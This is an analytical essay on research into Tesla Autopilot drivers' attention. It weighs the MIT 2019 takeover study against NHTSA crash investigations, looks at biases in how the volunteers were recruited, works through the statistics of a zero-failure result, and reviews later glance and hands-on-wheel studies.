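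The same study sampled 449 alerts for the driver to intervene, usually issued because the car had not detected hands on the wheel. In 118 of these, the driver's hands were in fact off the wheel, and in 23 of those 118 the driver did not react within five seconds. Few of those 23 cases were alarming. The researchers examined the most extreme ones and judged that the drivers were deliberately testing the system, mostly with their eyes on the road and their hands hovering near the wheel. None of the alerts accompanied a crash or near-crash. Still, starting from the car's alerts allowed the researchers to record failures to respond, whereas the MIT study started from the driver's response in nearly every case.

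Searching for hard braking doesn't remove the problem completely, because the driver or the car still has to brake. If a driver overlooks a ladder in the road and the car happens to pass beside it, the brake and steering data won't show the hazard. Random clips avoid that bias, but 15 seconds of highway driving will seldom include such a hazard.

The best design would be to identify hazards from the road video alone. One group of annotators, or an algorithm, would mark every lane closure, stopped vehicle and car cutting in, without seeing the driver or knowing whether Autopilot stayed on. A second group would then check where the driver was looking at those times. The MIT team had the video to do this, from synchronised road and face cameras that ran during 112,427 miles of Autopilot use. With a random sample of 1,000 hazards, it could have estimated a 10% miss rate to within about two percentage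 points, or slightly less precisely because each driver would contribute many hazards.

Such a study would measure whether drivers looked, and people can look at a hazard without noticing it. Researchers would also have to decide how to classify a driver who was watching but did nothing, as with the 300 hazards in the invented example. But the study would include a count of all the hazards, which the 2019 paper lacks.

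### Crashes in which nobody took over

The Drive noted that none of the MIT cars crashed. Investigations of crashes involving other Teslas describe hazards that drivers missed while Autopilot was on.

The NTSB investigated three of the fatal crashes. Joshua Brown died in one near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The agency attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention to the road for long periods.

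The second crash was in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Walter Huang had been using Autopilot in his Model X continuously for almost 19 minutes, according to the preliminary findings that IIHS summarised. In that time the car gave him two visual alerts and one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel. Seven seconds before the crash, it began to steer left into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp. Three seconds before, no longer behind a slower car, it began accelerating from 62 mph. It hit the barrier at about 71 mph without emergency braking, having detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. The sensor can miss a light grip, so that reading alone would not prove that he was inattentive. But the NTSB concluded in its final report that he had failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and because he relied too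 much on Autopilot.

In March 2019, a few weeks before the MIT paper made headlines, a Model 3 drove under a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the NTSB again found inattention due to over-reliance on Autopilot. The driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier, far too short a time for a vigilance decrement, so if the agency was right, his trust in the system must have come from earlier drives. Musk had blamed this sort of complacency for serious accidents.

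Investigators usually have to infer inattention from the absence of braking or steering, and like the MIT annotators, they already know the outcome. Sometimes they have more direct evidence. In Utah in 2018, a driver on Autopilot hit a stopped fire truck at 60 mph. She had been looking at her phone, and della Cava wrote that she had taken no part in the driving for 80 seconds. Near misses also sometimes surface by accident. The MIT annotators never recorded a late takeover, but Aylor pointed to one in a YouTube video, in which a driver near Chicago, filming himself on Autopilot, drops his phone just as the car is about to hit a barrier where the road splits.

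### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined these crashes as a group. Its investigation, EA22-002, began in June 2022 as an extension of an earlier inquiry and closed on 25 April 2024.

In one part of its work, NHTSA examined 16 crashes on controlled-access highways at scenes where emergency or road-maintenance vehicles were stopped. In the crashes with video, it found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before impact.

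Autopilot disengaged in these crashes, but far too late for anyone to respond. If one of the 16 had happened in a car MIT was studying, the sample would have included it as a disengagement started by the car, and the annotators could hardly have called the driver's response timely. Their method could therefore have detected a missed hazard that ended in a crash, but not the same lapse if the emergency vehicle had been parked one lane over and the car had passed it safely.

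The whole review was much larger. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation, the agency analysed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were too poor, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
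|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| Car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| Car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes most resemble missed hazards. Thirteen of them were fatal, and they account for all 14 deaths in the 467 crashes.

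NHTSA analysed 143 crashes in more detail, and for 109 of them it could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 (54%), and for more than ten in 19 (17%). At 65 mph a car covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds, which is twice the time American engineers allow for a driver to notice an obstacle and start braking. The drivers who had at least five seconds were therefore more than a fraction of a second too slow, and most of them seem not to have been watching the road.

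Turning the wheel can switch off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. In the 111 crashes involving accidental disengagement, the driver switched Autosteer off and then let the car leave the road, presumably believing that it was still steering itself. A driver can therefore start a disengagement without deciding to take over. The MIT sample may contain a few such slips that ended harmlessly, perhaps among the responses labelled "other".

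NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. It said the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could handle "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had already filed a recall (23V838) on 12 December 2023, covering every Tesla model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. Tesla said in the filing that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it proposed to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether the system was on.

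When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another, RQ24009, to find out whether the recall had worked. The agency has also investigated FSD (Supervised), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. It opened one investigation in October 2024 after crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility, and another in October 2025 over cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. Both concern errors by the system that the driver was supposed to guard against.

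### Why crashes give no rate of inattention

NHTSA's figures show that some Autopilot users missed hazards that were in plain view for five or ten seconds, but not how common this was. The invented driver crashed once in 1,000 hazards and was not watching at the time, so inattention was present in 100% of that driver's crashes, compared with 0.2% of the takeovers. The driver's true rate of inattention was 10%, which is far from the rate in either sample.

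To estimate from crashes what share of hazards drivers miss, we need to know how often a missed hazard ends in a crash. The 211 frontal crashes imply about 2.1 million missed hazards if one in 10,000 ends in a crash, and 211 million if one in a million does. We also need the total number of hazards drivers met, including those they watched carefully and those Autopilot handled while the driver wasn't looking, and NHTSA didn't have that total.

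NHTSA put crashes in the frontal group because an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften them, so the long visibility times in that group partly result from the sorting. They can't be used to estimate what share of all Autopilot crashes inattention caused. NHTSA also set aside some crashes because it had too little data to assess them, and some of those drivers may not have been watching either.

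Defenders of Autopilot could fairly add that drivers without automation also hit stopped vehicles while looking at their phones. Showing that Autopilot made this more likely would require comparing crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads. NHTSA's case was about design. It argued that Autopilot encouraged more confidence than other makers' systems did, while doing less to check that the driver was watching. That is a good reason to require better controls, regardless of how often the average owner looks away.

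The absence of crashes in the MIT data is no evidence against NHTSA's findings, because the study was far too small to expect one. Dividing Fridman's 2019 estimate of 1.88 billion Autopilot miles by the 211 frontal crashes gives one crash per 8.9 million miles. Crashes were probably less frequent than that, because the fleet drove many more miles before the count ended in 2023, although some crashes must have gone unreported. At one crash per 8.9 million miles, a study with 112,427 Autopilot miles had about a 1 in 80 chance of recording at least one. If NHTSA had learned of only a tenth of such crashes, the chance would still have been about 1 in 8.

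It is quite possible, then, that the MIT drivers' takeovers all came in time and that other owners died because they were not watching. The MIT researchers allowed for this, writing in a passage quoted in *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)* that some people may over-trust a system however it is designed, and that this minority could be large enough to "significantly offset" the vigilance of the majority across the whole fleet. Whether the study included any of that minority depends on who volunteered.

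## How far can 21 volunteers' cars stand for Autopilot users?

MIT began enrolling Tesla owners from the Boston area in February 2016, about four months after Tesla switched Autopilot on. It sought volunteers through flyers, social networks, forums, online referrals and word of mouth, according to Fridman and colleagues. The blog post *MIT $1000 study wants to analyze Model S drivers for a year* (2016) reported that a poster on a charging point near the campus offered $1,000 for a year of driving with three cameras in the car. The Drive's *MIT Researchers Paying Tesla Drivers For In-Car Surveillance Video* reported another $200 for anyone who referred a suitable owner.

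Digital Trends reported that volunteers needed a Model S or Model X that had Autopilot or could have it. They had to sign a consent form approved by an ethics board, let MIT install the equipment, turn up for maintenance and data collection, and accept window labels warning passengers and other drivers about the recording. MIT paid them for the time these tasks and the questionnaires took, and the design paper mentions no bonus for careful driving.

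Naturalistic studies usually rely on volunteers, because researchers can't force people to drive with a camera pointed at their face. But volunteers may differ from other owners, and the differences matter here if they made the volunteers more attentive.

### Who the drivers were

The best description of the Tesla drivers comes from a questionnaire that Seppelt and colleagues sent out in autumn 2016. Thirteen of the 17 participants they had enrolled completed it. Twelve of the 13 were men. The respondents were aged 21 to 75, with a mean age of 46.5, and their cars were 2015 and 2016 models.

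The 2019 paper used a few more cars, and no published breakdown seems to cover everyone who drove them. The number of drivers is also uncertain. In 2018, della Cava counted 34 owners for 22 cars because some couples shared a car, so the 21 cars probably had about 30 drivers. The partners may have made the whole group less male than the 13 people who answered the questionnaire.

All the owners came from greater Boston, though some may have driven far beyond it. Nobody has shown that Boston drivers supervise Autopilot better or worse than others. But the sample probably includes little driving on empty desert interstates, where supervising Autopilot is duller than on a Massachusetts commute.

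The researchers acknowledged the lack of teenage drivers, according to The Drive, and the youngest person in the survey was 21. Teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged drivers, but few of them can have been driving a Model S in 2016, so their absence barely distorts the picture of Autopilot users at the time. It matters more for later years. In *MIT-AVT*, a video about adding a Model 3 to the fleet, the presenter said the new car was more affordable and would let more people use the technology.

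### Did MIT screen and train them?

Niedermeyer's most specific criticism of the sample was that MIT had put its drivers through "extensive screening and grooming". He listed a criminal background check, a driving record review, and more training than buyers of cars with Autopilot get. MIT did all of this, but for people who borrowed MIT's own cars for a month.

The borrowers had to pass both checks before they got a car. They then had about an hour and a half of training, followed by at least 30 minutes on a highway with a researcher who could answer questions. The features listed for the training include Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise, but not Autopilot. Drivers in the long-term study used their own cars and took part for more than a year each. Fridman and colleagues describe no background check, record review or training for them.

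Niedermeyer described the two groups correctly and at first said only that screening skewed the short-term data. But he later predicted that vigilance would decline among users "who received no special screening or training", as if the drivers in the Autopilot paper had received some. That objection would be fair only if some of the paper's 21 Teslas belonged to MIT.

MIT almost certainly owned none of the 21 cars. Seppelt and colleagues called all 17 of their Teslas "driver-owned", and della Cava described the 22 cars of 2018 as a test group of volunteer owners. Owners seem to have volunteered the cars with second-generation hardware too. In the Tesla Motors Club forum post *Mass owners of AP2 vehicles please contact me to earn $$..seriously*, jmanning (2017) invited Massachusetts owners of those newer cars to join for $1,000 a year. jmanning was already taking part with a privately owned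 Model S. The Model 3 is the one possible exception, because the presenter of the video did not say who owned it. If MIT did own it and it was in the 2019 data, it was only one of the 21 cars.

The owners don't seem to have been coached to use Autopilot carefully. Only six of the 13 surveyed said they had learned about it from the owner's manual. Seven said they often used it in rain or snow, which the manual warned could impair the system.

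A milder selection bias is still likely. Someone who agrees to keep maintenance appointments and hand over a year of data is probably more conscientious than the average driver, and someone who texts at the wheel every day may not want a camera in the car. There is no direct evidence of either effect in this study, but I expect both would make the sample more careful than average. The direction of the bias is less clear for some of the better-known objections.

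### Early adopters, fans and shareholders

The drivers were early adopters, since MIT enrolled many of them within about a year of Autopilot's release. The researchers also conceded that Tesla owners were "tech savvy", according to The Drive. This could make them more or less attentive than other users. People who follow every software update may know where Autopilot fails and take over sooner, but they may also enjoy testing its limits. Della Cava wrote that most Tesla owners were so fond of the semi-autonomous features that they used them regularly, and in extreme cases filmed themselves while the car drove.

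Recruitment probably favoured Tesla enthusiasts. MIT left flyers at a Tesla service centre, and at least one participant looked for other volunteers on an owners' forum. Fridman also presented the study at TMC Connect, an event for members of that forum. The $200 referral reward would have brought in participants' friends, who may well have held similar opinions. Nobody seems to have measured how much keener on Tesla these drivers were than other owners.

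Share ownership among the study's participants is conjecture. Niedermeyer wrote that "a high percentage" of Tesla owners held the company's stock, but he gave no figure for owners in general or for the participants. Seppelt and colleagues describe a questionnaire about demographics, the car and its purchase, and the use of Autopilot, but mention no question about shares.

Niedermeyer argued that fans and shareholders would "perform" high levels of safety for a study that they expected to vindicate Autopilot. They may have had some reason to expect that. The invitation was fairly neutral, with the researchers saying in Electrek's *Tesla drivers can earn up to $1,000* that they wanted to know "which technologies promote safe driving". But Electrek later reported that Fridman was presenting the study as a way to prove that driving with features like Autopilot's was safer than driving without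 them. That is Electrek's paraphrase, and it may be stronger than what he said. A volunteer who had heard something like it would have known which result was welcome.

Drivers would have had to keep up this performance for a year or more, through hundreds of commutes. Much inattention is also involuntary, so they couldn't have prevented every lapse. But they could have left their phones in their pockets, and that alone might have prevented some of the worst ones. The argument is plausible, but Niedermeyer offered no evidence that any driver in the study behaved this way.

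### Driving in front of cameras

All the participants knew that MIT was recording them, and labels on the windows constantly reminded them. The cameras also had microphones. MIT tried to make the rest of the equipment easy to forget by hiding the cables under the interior trim and the recorder in the boot.

The commenter on Rei's Slashdot story who claimed to have driven in the study also described being filmed. They said they had seen a flyer at the Tesla service centre in Watertown, Massachusetts, and that MIT had fitted the cameras in September 2016. They rarely remembered the cameras, "probably 1% of the time", but paid extra attention when they did. This is one anonymous driver's account, and they may be a poor judge of their own habits.

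The idea that filming changed the result is conjecture. Any effect would probably fade over a year, and filmed volunteers in later studies still had lapses. The MIT team could have tested for this by comparing each driver's first month with the later ones. If drivers had looked at their phones much more by the sixth month, that would have suggested that their early behavior was partly a response to the cameras.

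The rules for deleting trips are a more concrete problem. Fridman and colleagues removed trips by drivers who had not consented to the study, as ethics rules require. That would exclude a friend or teenage child who borrowed the car and might have known little about Autopilot. They also removed any trips, dates or times that a participant asked them to. A driver could therefore have had an embarrassing near miss deleted, and even one such request would matter because the published count of late responses is zero. There is no sign that anyone did this, and most requests may have concerned private journeys, but the design paper doesn't report how many trips the team removed at participants' request.

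### What zero late responses can exclude

Even a random draw of 21 cars would have been a small sample of Autopilot users. Another commenter on Slashdot objected that "0%" was not believable without a confidence interval, and the calculation is short. Let p be the true chance that a response is late. If n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no late response at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

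(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

For the study's 8,729 takeovers, the bound is about 3/8,729, or one late response in 2,900. If the labels are right, this is a reasonable limit for the people in the study. It holds even if some of them were more careful than others, because it applies to their average over these takeovers.

The bound does not apply to other drivers. The 8,729 cases came from only 21 cars, an average of 416 per car, and the same person's takeovers tend to be alike. If a careful commuter had already made 300 good takeovers, we would learn almost nothing about other drivers from another hundred.

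To learn about other drivers, it makes more sense to count each car once. With 21 cars, the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13%. A perfect record in 21 cars is therefore compatible with about 13% of all cars having a driver inattentive enough to respond late at least once during such a study.

| Share of cars with an inattentive driver | Chance that 21 random cars include none |
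|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 5% |

The 13% limit is approximate. Counting 30 drivers instead of 21 cars would lower it to about 10%. But some owners probably used Autopilot much more than others, and if 15 of the cars supplied nearly all the cases, the limit would be about 18%. Even with all 21 cars counted, it would be about 27% if an inattentive driver had only an even chance of producing a late response while MIT was recording. All of these figures assume a random sample, and no formula can correct for how MIT found its volunteers.

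### A careless few in a large fleet

The limit per car matters because people use Autopilot in different ways. *How do drivers use automation?*, a survey of Tesla owners, sorted them into four classes by how often and in what conditions they used the system. A single driver can also account for most of the bad behaviour. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later study of 14 people new to Autopilot. It counted 16 lockouts, in which the car disables the system after the driver has ignored its warnings. One driver caused 12 of them, so the researchers would have counted only four if that person had not volunteered.

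An invented fleet shows how easily a minority of misusers could offset the vigilant majority, as the MIT authors warned in the passage quoted in *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*. Suppose that 95% of drivers respond late once in 100,000 tricky situations, and the other 5% once in 100. If everyone meets the same number of situations, the rate for the whole fleet is

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 0.00051,

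or about one late response in 2,000. The careless 5% account for 98% of them. In a fleet of two million cars, roughly the number in Tesla's 2023 recall, they would be 100,000 drivers.

A study of 21 random cars from this fleet, with 416 tricky situations each, would find no late responses about 32% of the time. The resulting upper bound would be one late response in 2,900 situations, which is lower than the fleet's true rate. The labels and arithmetic would be correct, but the sample would have missed the careless drivers.

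Adding drivers would have helped much more than adding miles. It would take about 300 drivers with perfect records to bring the limit below 1%, while 120, the number Russell and colleagues recruited, would bring it to about 2.5%. If MIT had collected the same 8,700 or so cases from 300 cars in the invented fleet, about 29 from each, it would have been less likely to catch any particular careless driver. But the sample would have included about 15 such drivers, and the chance of a perfect record would have fallen from 32% to about 2%.

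## What did glances and hands in the same study's cars show?

The MIT-AVT cameras also recorded where Tesla owners looked and what they did with their hands between takeovers, while Autopilot was steering. Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer of MIT analysed samples of this video in three papers published in 2020 and 2021. Mehler and Reimer had also worked on the 2019 paper. The four found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, often for longer at a time, and that many took both hands off the wheel.

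This is compatible with the 2019 finding, because a driver can fall well short of continuous attention and still take over in time. The 2019 paper looked at whether drivers had control of the car by the time it mattered. Morando and his co-authors studied continuous attention, which partial automation officially requires.

### Before and after a takeover

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, studied drivers who switched Autopilot off on the highway when there was no danger. Off-road glances fell from 36% before the switch to 24% after it. In 33% of the events, the driver had no hands on the wheel beforehand.

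An off-road glance is any look away from the road ahead, even at a mirror, so the 24% is not a sign of bad driving. The figure for hands is harder to excuse because Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

These results depend less on the annotators' judgement than the 2019 labels do. A coder has to decide whether the driver's eyes are on the road, a mirror or the centre screen, but not when a hazard began or whether a response was quick enough. One person coded each video, and the team checked how well its coders agreed, according to *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild* (Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), which used MIT-AVT video of non-critical Autopilot takeovers to train glance-recognition software.

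Most takeovers of this kind are uneventful. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) sorted 525 Autopilot takeovers by eight men in the MIT-AVT programme according to how the car moved over the next ten seconds. In 324, the car was doing 63 mph on average and the driver hardly braked or steered afterwards. In another 119, the driver slowed down by about 17 mph on average. In 221 of the 525 takeovers (42%), the car moved onto an exit, a connecting road or a minor road within a minute. Drivers can see an exit coming, and many will know it from previous trips.

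### Longer looks at the lap and the screen

The 36% doesn't show what drivers were looking at or for how long. A driver who checks the mirrors every few seconds and one who reads a long message could produce the same percentage. Morando, Gershon and colleagues distinguished these patterns in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), using 290 periods of highway driving around non-critical takeovers that the driver started.

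The researchers classed off-road glances at the mirrors and side windows as related to driving, and glances down (at a phone or the driver's lap) or at the central touchscreen as unrelated (Ulitskaya, 2021, *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*). With Autopilot on, drivers made fewer driving-related glances. Glances down and at the touchscreen were the most frequent off-road glances and the longest. The division is imperfect because Teslas show a navigation map on the touchscreen, so a driver looking for the next exit would be counted as looking at something unrelated to driving.

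According to ScienceAlert, 22% of glances to the lap and screen lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% in manual driving. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports this as a 425% increase, which is consistent with the two percentages after rounding. It also reports that the average glance to this area grew by 0.3 seconds. Most glances were therefore still short, and the larger change was in the share of long ones.

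Two seconds is a common threshold because longer looks away from the road are associated with a higher risk of crashing. A car at 65 mph covers about 190 feet in that time. But the evidence for the threshold comes mostly from ordinary driving, where nobody is steering while the driver looks away. With Autopilot on, the car stays in its lane during most of these looks, so a two-second glance is probably less dangerous. It is still dangerous if Autopilot makes a mistake in that time, such as failing to recognise a stopped vehicle ahead.

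The researchers used a Bayesian mixed model to estimate these changes. It has one part for how long a glance lasts and another for where the eyes go next. In simplified form, the part for duration is

g(expected duration) = b₀ + b₁A + u_d

where A is 1 with Autopilot on and 0 with it off, so b₁ is the change that goes with Autopilot. The term u_d stands for driver d's own habits. It makes the model "mixed", and it helps to keep one person who always takes long looks, and who supplied many of the epochs, from passing for a general pattern. The function g, often a logarithm, lets the model handle durations, which can't be negative. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for b₁, with a probability attached to each.

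The model can generate artificial sequences of glances by repeatedly drawing a location, a duration and the next location. Engineers could use these sequences in safety simulations. They resembled the real sequences across drivers, which supports the model's fit but doesn't show that drivers outside the sample behave the same way.

On-road glances hardly changed in length, so drivers did not make up for longer looks away by watching the road for longer in between. If the 36% and 24% are shares of time, drivers looked away for 0.56 seconds for every second they looked at the road before the takeover, and 0.32 seconds after it. The time away between two looks at the road must then have been nearly 80% longer with Autopilot on. An extra 0.3 seconds per look at the screen probably explains only part of that. The rest would come from drivers replacing quick mirror checks with longer looks at the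 screen or their lap.

### Attention fell as soon as Autopilot came on

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, used recordings of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to examine whether drivers' attention slips gradually during a drive or drops as soon as the car starts steering. They coded where drivers looked and how they held the wheel around when drivers switched Autopilot on and off, and during steady use.

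Drivers' attention dropped as soon as they engaged Autopilot. Glances down and to the centre screen rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. That probably means 32 percentage points, since people rarely take both hands off the wheel when steering themselves, and a one-third increase in something so rare would hardly be worth reporting. Drivers behaved this way until they were about to take back control.

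These owners had only just started supervising when they began to look away, which is too soon for a vigilance decrement. Complacency carried over from earlier trips better explains such a quick drop. Some owners may also have switched Autopilot on because they wanted to do something else, such as read a message. Their attention would then have dropped at once even if they didn't trust Autopilot very much.

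This means that limiting how long people can use Autopilot without a break would probably not have solved the problem in these cars, although vigilance could still decline over time on longer or emptier drives.

### Was manual driving a fair comparison?

In the 2020 paper and the glance model, manual driving means the few seconds just after the driver takes over from Autopilot. Those seconds are unusual because the driver may be leaving the highway or closing on slower traffic, and probably watches the road more carefully than on a quiet stretch. That would exaggerate the difference between Autopilot and manual driving.

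The Autopilot data are unusual too, because they come from the seconds before a takeover. If attention recovers as the takeover approaches, drivers looked away less in those seconds than in the middle of the drive, which would make the difference look too small. The other bias has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which is larger.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* provides a useful check because its data around the start of Autopilot use include manual driving that doesn't follow a takeover. Drivers tend to turn Autopilot on when the road is easy, which probably makes manual drivers look less attentive in this baseline, but the drop still appeared. Ebel and colleagues excluded any touchscreen use during which the level of automation changed, and they also found that drivers' glances at the screen in Mercedes test cars were 20% longer when the car was steering and controlling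 its speed. The timing of the manual baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The volunteers were also probably more careful than other owners, and they knew they were on camera. Both facts made the 2019 paper's good results less convincing, but they make these results more convincing, because careful people who know they are being filmed should look at their phones less. The small number of drivers is a problem for both sets of results. Sixteen owners are enough to show that the behaviour exists, but not to estimate how common it is among Tesla's customers.

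### Were they the same drivers?

The later papers very likely included some of the same people as the 2019 paper, so the two sets of results need reconciling. According to Electrek, the glance model used data from the long-term study of Model S and Model X owners that Fridman had led. That study had reached nearly 500,000 miles, compared with 323,384 in the 2019 paper.

The size of the fleet also points to a large overlap. MIT's fleet included 23 Teslas in 2017, and the 2019 paper used 21. If the 16 owners in the proceedings paper each drove a different one of those 23 cars, at least 14 of their cars were also in the 2019 data. That figure is rough because the fleet may have changed after 2017 and some couples shared a car. MIT does not seem to have published anything that would let outsiders match drivers between the two papers.

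Far fewer of the takeovers can appear in both datasets. Even if all 290 epochs in the glance model were also in the 2019 dataset, they would make up only 1.5% of its 18,928 annotated disengagements. If they were spread evenly over the nearly 500,000 miles, and the 2019 miles were part of that total, about 190 would fall within the earlier data, and fewer after night clips were removed. Some of those could have counted as "tricky situations" in 2019 and as non-critical later, because many of the "tricky" scenes were probably routine.

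Several news reports made the group of drivers seem much larger than it was. The Independent's *Tesla drivers are ‘inattentive’ when using Autopilot because they have ‘incorrect expectations’* (2021) referred to 290 drivers, and Ulitskaya to 290 subjects, but 290 was the number of epochs. Readers who compared 290 drivers with the 21 cars in the 2019 study could easily have concluded that a far bigger study had overturned a small one, but both drew on much the same small fleet.

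### How drivers can look away often and still take over in time

Whether a lapse matters depends on how long the driver looks away and how soon they need to notice the hazard. A driver who looks down for two seconds will still notice a lane closure half a mile away in time, but the same look could be disastrous if the car in front brakes hard.

Suppose a driver looks away for L seconds, then at the road for G seconds, and keeps alternating. A hazard appears at a random moment, and the driver has to notice it within T seconds. If L is longer than T, the share of hazards the driver notices too late is

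(L − T) / (L + G)

and otherwise it is zero. The drivers in the table below all look away a third of the time.

| Pattern of glances | Must notice within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | Within 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second away, 2 on the road | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 seconds away, 4 on the road | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 seconds away, 10 on the road | 27% | 20% | 7% |

The formula is generous to drivers because it assumes that they notice a hazard as soon as they look up. Even so, a driver who regularly looks away for five seconds would be late for more than a quarter of sudden hazards, though never for those visible for longer than five seconds, such as signposted roadworks or a familiar exit.

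About nine-tenths of the takeovers in the 2019 sample were anticipatory, so drivers could have looked away often beforehand without affecting the result. Long looks away should have mattered more in the roughly 390 cases where drivers had to react quickly.

Drivers also choose when to look away. In an experiment described by He, DeGuzman and Donmez, people looked at the road more when there were breaks in the lane markings, which was where the lane-keeping system tended to fail. Similarly, an owner who knows that Autopilot struggles at a particular junction can read a message a mile before it and put the phone down in time, but this protects them only where they expect trouble.

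The glance data therefore don't show that the drivers were unsafe. The researchers acknowledged this in a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021): "it is unknown what is a sufficient level of attention with automation". They added that whether a driver who looks away is inattentive depends on the driving situation. They did not link any long glance to a missed hazard, and could hardly have done so because the takeovers were non-critical. They did suggest that the change in behaviour might call for better systems to manage drivers' attention. The 2019 researchers had also left room for such systems, so the two groups were closer on policy than the headlines suggested.

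### Why were drivers looking away just before they took over?

The 36% comes from the period shortly before a takeover. Drivers' eyes should be on the road then if they look away when little is happening and look back in time to take over.

Mirror checks before lane changes can't be the main explanation, because in the glance model, drivers made fewer driving-related glances before the takeover and looked more at their lap and the screen than they did afterward.

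Averaging better explains at least part of the figure. If drivers looked away 50% of the time in the first half of the period before a takeover and 22% in the second half, the average would be 36%, even though they were watching fairly closely by the end. The 16 owners in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* changed their behaviour as they approached the takeover, which suggests that their attention recovered in a similar way, but the average alone does not show how fully.

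The takeovers also required little preparation. A driver taking the usual exit with no one in the way can look at the screen until a few seconds beforehand and still look up and take the wheel in plenty of time.

So the 36% is compatible with takeovers that came in time, but it makes them much weaker evidence that the driver had been watching the road beforehand. The figure for hands has a similar effect. A third of takeovers began with no hands on the wheel, which doesn't matter at a planned exit but could delay the driver's response to a sudden hazard. The 2019 paper's claim that drivers maintained functional vigilance holds up reasonably well for their choice of when to take over. The glance data suggest some loss in the other half of the definition, the ability to detect critical signals, especially those that appear suddenly.

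The two sets of results are hardest to reconcile on the roughly 390 quick reactions. Suppose that drivers using Autopilot spend 18% of the time looking at their lap or the screen, roughly as in the proceedings paper, and that 22% of these looks last three seconds and the rest last one. Drivers would then spend about 5.5% of the time looking down with more than a second left before they looked up. If 390 hazards appeared at random moments, about 21 should have come at such a time, too early in the look for the driver to react within one second, but the 2019 annotators found no late responses.

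These numbers are rough, since the 18% may be a share of glances rather than of time, and the 16 owners were on free-flowing highways. Drivers probably looked at the road more in heavy traffic, where sudden difficulties are more common. That may have prevented many of the 21, but it would have had to prevent nearly all of them. The annotators may instead have started timing only when the danger became pressing, so a driver could have finished a three-second look at the screen and still counted as timely. Both explanations could be partly right, and the glance data make the second harder to dismiss.

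## What have later field studies of other cars and drivers found?

The owners in the glance studies already knew Autopilot, so recordings of them could not show how their habits had formed. In several later studies, researchers lent cars to people who were new to partial automation and filmed them from the first day. Some, but not all, of these drivers became more distracted as they got used to the system. None of these later studies used the MIT group's 2019 measure.

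### A month with a borrowed Model 3

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS and MIT ran the study jointly, using cars from the MIT-AVT programme. After a training session, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

Autopilot still used the steering wheel to check that drivers were engaged, and did not yet use the driver-facing camera. If the car sensed no force on the wheel, it showed a silent attention reminder on the central screen, with a flashing blue light. A driver who did nothing for about 15 seconds usually heard a tone, then two tones, then a continuous one. When the continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

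The drivers set off 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips, and 98% of these ended at the silent stage. Mueller and colleagues estimated how the rates changed from week to week:

| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts (count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the last week, drivers were getting a silent reminder about every three miles, 26% more often than in the first week. Escalated reminders had become 64% less common. That drop is statistically significant, but its size is much less certain than that of the 26% increase, because only 72 reminders escalated in the whole month.

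Video from around the silent reminders showed that the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points, and so did the share spent looking down or over the shoulder.

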